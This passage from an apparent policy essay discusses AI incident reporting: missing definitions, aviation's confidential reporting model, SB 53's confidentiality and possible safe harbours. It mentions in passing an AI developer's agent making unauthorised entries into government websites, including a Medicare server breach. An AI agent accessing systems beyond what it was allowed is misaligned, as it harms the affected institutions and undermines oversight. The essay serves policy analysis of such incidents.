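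Finally, there is no agreed definition of an incident. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) cites research that found no standard definitions, reporting formats or incentives to disclose. The voluntary public databases of AI incidents also use different definitions. This lack of agreement could explain how OpenAI handled the German wiki, which it compared to cases it had already disclosed, and the failed attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It does not explain the handling of the Medicare breach, because an unauthorised entry into a government's server is an incident under any sensible definition, and OpenAI's security team had documented it as a breach.

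### What protection from blame changes

Aviation offers a model for making reports less risky for the people who file them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. This gives pilots a reason to report near-misses that nobody else saw.

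Pilots also have a stronger personal interest in preventing crashes than a developer has in preventing its agent from entering a distant government's website. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined the approach behind SB 53, similarly says that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters have a common interest in monitoring, or when governments add incentives such as safe harbours, which protect reporters from legal consequences. Developers share an interest in stopping distillation and already exchange information about it, but they probably need legal protection to report their own failures.

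SB 53 provides some confidentiality by exempting incident reports from public records requests, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that officials may share the reports within government. Each additional reader could leak a report. If the confidential report in the table had a 10% chance of leaking, and a leak would cost a further $100 million, its expected cost would rise from $20 million to $30 million. The threshold would rise from 10% to 15%, still far below the 50% for a public report.

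Nobody outside the state government can yet tell whether this confidentiality has led developers to report incidents, because California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel describes a proposal for a public registry of AI incidents, like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. If the registry named companies, they would again have a reason not to report. Publishing anonymous accounts instead would let other developers learn from an incident without being told which company reported it, though they might still recognise a well-known case.

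Protection could help most with near-misses and cautious notices like the one to Services Australia, but it would not help with events that a developer has not noticed.

A careless developer might also report an incident mainly to escape punishment. Legislators could limit the waiver to penalties for the incident itself and exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings. They could also let victims keep their right to sue, although developers would then still have one of their main reasons to keep quiet.
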